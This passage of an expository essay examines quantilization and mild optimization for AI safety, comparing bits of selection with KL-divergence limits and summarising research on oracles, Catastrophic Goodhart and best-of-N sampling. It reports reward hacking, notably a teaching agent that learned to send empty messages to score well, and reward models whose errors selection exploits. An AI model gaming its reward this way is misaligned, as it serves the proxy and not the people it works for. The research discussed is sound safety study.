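In an experiment in the same paper, a small budget was enough for a simpler kind of bad behavior. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, a language model, played the student. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by another model. Mixtral was also the agent's base distribution, and the KL divergence over the whole conversation was capped at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

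The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used very little, because the model readily predicts that a simple pattern will continue. With a budget of 20 nats, longer conversations contained an even higher proportion of empty messages.

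GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations and judged the unmodified model better than the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. A quantilizer with 10 nats of selection would draw from the best 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they conclude that the agent had moved further from human behavior than from the model of it.

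That conclusion depends on a guess about the training data, and the silence was awkward rather than catastrophic. The experiment also leaves one step of the theory untested, as the paper acknowledges. In the theorem, the strategy is simple because a short program can search for whatever scores best, whereas silence is simple without such a search and happened to score well.

The paper's proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible theories about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three theories give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. The designers can make it as likely as they want that the set contains the true theory. If it does, no action is more probable under the imitator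 than under the person. A quantilizer that kept every action below 1/q times the imitator's probability would also keep it below 1/q times the person's, so Taylor's bound would again apply to real human behavior. Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator.

Commenters on LessWrong's page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* questioned how much such an agent could achieve. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that if past rewards are a good enough guide to a new situation, past behavior probably is too. A third thought that rewards carry over to new situations better than behavior does, since a person can recognize that malaria has been cured without being able to imagine taking the steps that cured it. A pessimistic imitator would give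 such steps little or no probability, so an agent that relied on it would have to stop and ask for help.

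## Whether a limit on bits fails as a safety measure

Even if a quantilizer were exactly equivalent to an optimizer with bounded output, that alone would not show that quantilizers fail. itaibn0 also needs the second premise, that people at MIRI were dissatisfied with restricting an AI's input and output, but cites no source for it and doesn't explain why they were dissatisfied. The reason matters because an AI with restricted output might still be dangerous, or might be safe but too weak to be worth building.

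### Dangerous or merely weak

Most of the writing on restricted output is about oracles, AIs that only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reviewed ways of controlling them in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which Armstrong co-wrote, is more favorable to very short answers. One of its two designs, a low-bandwidth oracle, relies on limiting how much information the AI can transmit.

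The complaint about weakness appears on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote many entries on AI alignment. One entry describes an AI that only reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. According to the entry, people might be able to build such a system safely, but nobody can see how to save the world with it.

itaibn0's proof passes on the complaint about weakness but not the one about danger. It equates scores on the proxy utility, so if an optimizer with n bits of output scores too low to be useful, so does the matching quantilizer. Danger depends on hidden costs, which the proof leaves out, and a short answer can do great harm if people or machines act on it.

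The objection that a limit on bits makes a system weak is somewhat less convincing when γ is based on human behavior. Although a bridge design would not fit in a ten-bit answer, a quantilizer with ten bits of selection can output a complete one, because γ copies the work of engineers and the quantilizer only has to choose among the resulting designs.

### How many bits a task needs

Let s be the probability that a draw from γ accomplishes the task, and d the probability that it causes a disaster. If the proxy ranks successes above failures, a quantilizer with q = s always succeeds. This takes log2(1/s) bits of selection. The chance of disaster is at most d/s. The table assumes that people cause a disaster once in a billion attempts at the task.

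| How often people succeed | Bits needed to succeed every time | Largest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | certain |

A ten-bit limit allows hidden costs to grow by a factor of 1,024, and a twenty-bit limit by about a million. A quantilizer is therefore both useful and safe at tasks where people succeed much more often than they cause disasters, such as making coffee. For a project that people would complete once in a trillion attempts, the limit doesn't guarantee safety unless disasters are even rarer. Nobody knows the success rate or the disaster rate precisely for ambitious projects.

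The last column is a worst case, in which every disaster also counts as a success. If disasters are independent of success, selecting for success leaves their probability at one in a billion. The theorem gives the same bound in both cases because it makes no assumption about how the proxy relates to the hidden cost.

Designers can also use up bits without noticing, since prompting a language model counts as selection. Carey calls the guarantees that remain after prompting very weak in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021). If a person would choose each word about one time in a hundred, a ten-word prompt reaches the 66 bits of the earlier example, more than twice the number at which the limit in the table runs out.

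### How bits add up over many decisions

The bits from successive choices add up, as they do for the words of a prompt. An agent that makes ten decisions, each with q = 0.1, can make any particular sequence of ten actions up to 10^10 times more likely, which is about 33 bits. That factor applies to a harm that requires all ten actions.

But if each decision has its own hidden cost and the total is their sum, the factor is still only 10, because each term is at most ten times what it would be under γ. This assumes that the agent's earlier choices do not change the situations it faces later.

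Taylor studied a case of this kind, a series of independent games in which utilities and costs add up. A small calculation shows one way the weakness in repeated games that MIRI concedes can arise. Take 100 games that a person wins half the time:

- An agent that treats the whole series as one action and draws from the top 10% of series wins about 59 games. Its hidden costs can grow tenfold.
- An agent that draws from the top 50% of actions in each game wins all 100. If costs add up across games, they can at most double.

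Quantilizing each game separately is better on both counts, as long as costs add up. But it makes some series of actions 2^100 times likelier, so it gives no useful protection against a harm that builds up over the whole series. One forum commenter considers quantilization safe when the agent acts like a slightly lucky human, but warned that repeated quantilizing could produce an unaligned intelligence that uses human-like behaviors for its own purposes.

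Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, extended quantilization to decisions that affect one another. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, in which the agent is always in one of a fixed set of states, and its action determines the odds of the next state. Rewards and hidden penalties depend on the state, and later ones count for less. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time, discounted in the same way, that an agent following policy π spends in state s, and let σ be the base policy. Kosoy's agent chooses π to maximize

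expected reward − η · max_s [Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)],

where η is the most that the hidden penalty can average under σ. This has the same form as the earlier guarantee of proxy utility minus k/q, with the largest ratio of time shares in place of 1/q.

The agent's penalty thus depends on the final change in how it spends its time, regardless of how many decisions produced that change. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time in harmful states, an agent whose largest ratio is 10 spends at most 1% there. Kosoy proved that a computer can find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. With the usual discounting, the policy needs to depend only on the current state, although it may have to choose actions at random.

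This solves the accumulation problem when harm depends on the agent's state. If harm depends on the whole history, each history needs its own state. Ten decisions with ten options each already produce 10^10 histories. The base policy may give a particular history a tiny probability, so keeping the ratio small means giving up most of the selection that made separate decisions effective.

### Average ratios and largest ratios

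Many other methods of mild optimization limit the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from a base distribution, as in the teaching experiment with Mixtral. For an agent that takes action a with probability P(a), it is

KL = Σ P(a) · log2(P(a)/γ(a)).

Bits of selection depend on the largest ratio, while KL divergence is the average log ratio. Since an average cannot exceed the maximum, an agent with n bits of selection has a KL divergence of at most n bits. A KL divergence of n bits, however, still allows far more than n bits of selection.

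An agent could imitate γ 99% of the time and otherwise take one bizarre action that has probability 2^-500 under γ. The bizarre action has a log ratio of about 493 bits, but it contributes only 1% of that to the average.

| Measure of departure from γ | Value for this agent |
|---|---|
| Average of the log ratio (KL divergence) | 4.9 bits |
| Logarithm of the average ratio | 487 bits |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio (bits of selection) | 493 bits |

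A KL limit of five bits allows this agent. A quantilizer with 4.9 bits takes the bizarre action with probability at most about 30 × 2^-500, which is effectively zero. If the action is catastrophic, the quantilizer's limit is a far stronger safeguard, even though both limits are about five bits.

The gap matters because developers who train language models on human preferences often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average U and a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from X and V is light-tailed, these policies achieve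 no more true utility than the base model.

The proof moves a little probability to extreme rewards, so that rewards above a threshold t have a total probability of c/t. They then add at least about c to the average reward, because each is larger than t. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of one over their original probability. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises.

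For example, suppose the base model produces a reward above t with probability t^-3, for t of at least 1, so that the average reward is 1.5. A policy that raises the probability of rewards above a million to 1 in 10,000 has an average reward of about 150. It multiplies the probability of those rewards by 10^14, but its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.0045 bits. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could multiply the probability of any output by at most 1.004.

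The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. In one test, they used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. They then used a search algorithm to find texts with unusually high scores. Llama would write the best one with a probability of around 2^-1933, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, or about 19 bits. The average reward would rise by only about 0.02. A 19-bit KL limit would therefore permit a 1% chance of a text that Llama would almost never write, but an agent would have little incentive to produce it.

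Quantilizers are still partly vulnerable to heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that samples from the base distribution on condition that U exceeds a threshold, which is effectively a quantilizer. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true utility of the selected actions returns to the base distribution's average, because the agent ends up selecting for error alone. Taylor's bound still holds in this case.

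If X is independent of V and its tail is light enough, true utility instead grows without limit, provided V has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption. In a counterexample from the same paper, V is normally distributed, and errors are large for outputs of ordinary quality and absent for all others. Nearly every output with an extremely high score is then an ordinary one with a large error, even though no tail is heavy.

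### What happens when language models pick the best of N

Best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks one of N answers from a language model, is the closest widely used method to quantilization. It applies at most log2(N) bits of selection, so expected hidden harm grows at most N-fold, as it did for the coffee robot.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a slower rate of growth by assuming instead that the reward model's squared error averages ε² over the language model's ordinary answers. The loss from exploiting errors is then at most about √N · ε. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, then ignoring constants, the loss can reach 0.1 at N = 100 and the whole scale at N = 10,000. They also constructed problems in which the loss does grow at about this rate, so the danger is not just an artifact of a loose bound.

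They found that the difference between average and largest ratios matters here too. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N is close to the best possible method if an ideal answerer makes no answer much more likely than the language model does, but it can fall well short if only the average ratio is small. Their alternative algorithm penalizes the average ratio. This penalty is much stricter about rare actions than KL divergence is, as the second row of the table above shows. The algorithm's guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

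In their experiments, the small language model Phi-3-Mini answered grade-school arithmetic questions (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). At N = 8,192 (13 bits of selection), its accuracy changed by the following percentages relative to its usual accuracy.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
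| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The margins of error are about one percentage point for GSM8K but four to six for the other two, so the only clear loss is OASST's on GSM8K. Even so, with the same 13 bits, results got worse with one reward model and much better with another. The new algorithm turned that loss into a gain of 0.9%, which is within the margin of error, and in many other cases the two methods' results were too close to tell apart.

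The damage can also be much worse, even with fewer bits. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used OASST to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. By N = 512, or nine bits, accuracy had fallen from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

Yu and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score. At N = 512, or nine bits, this raised accuracy to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model scored 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so using the reward model lowered accuracy on that benchmark.

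None of these experiments tests Taylor's bound. Wrong answers are so common that N times their usual frequency exceeds 100% after a few samples, and the bound then allows any result. The experiments show that selection can start to do harm after only a few bits, but not how the probability of a rare catastrophe grows.

The choice of measure also affects how bad best-of-N looks. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges it by how often the chosen answer wins a head-to-head comparison, instead of by average reward. The paper proves that best-of-N is optimal by this measure under weak conditions and with a well-chosen N. Best-of-N can still exploit errors when N is too large, and the paper proposes a variant that provably does not.

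Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation of why accuracy rises and then falls. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the side with the higher average score tends to win. With many, the side with the wider spread does. If scores are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, and if μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c, wrong answers catch up at roughly

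N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, N* is about 7, or three bits. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, N* is about 3,000, or between 11 and 12 bits. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore nearly quadruple the number of bits that are safe to use.

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair and six reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average in 89% of cases, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This resembles Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, in which the outputs with the largest errors are not especially good.

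They also used the formula to decide when to stop sampling. Their program estimates the two groups from the scores alone, without labels for which answers are correct, and stops once N passes the estimated N*. With a reward model that was especially prone to this failure, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N on the data where accuracy would have fallen, and used far fewer samples. It brought no gain where accuracy kept rising. The method needs scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, so it does not yet extend to open-ended tasks, where the hidden harms that worried Taylor are most likely to arise.
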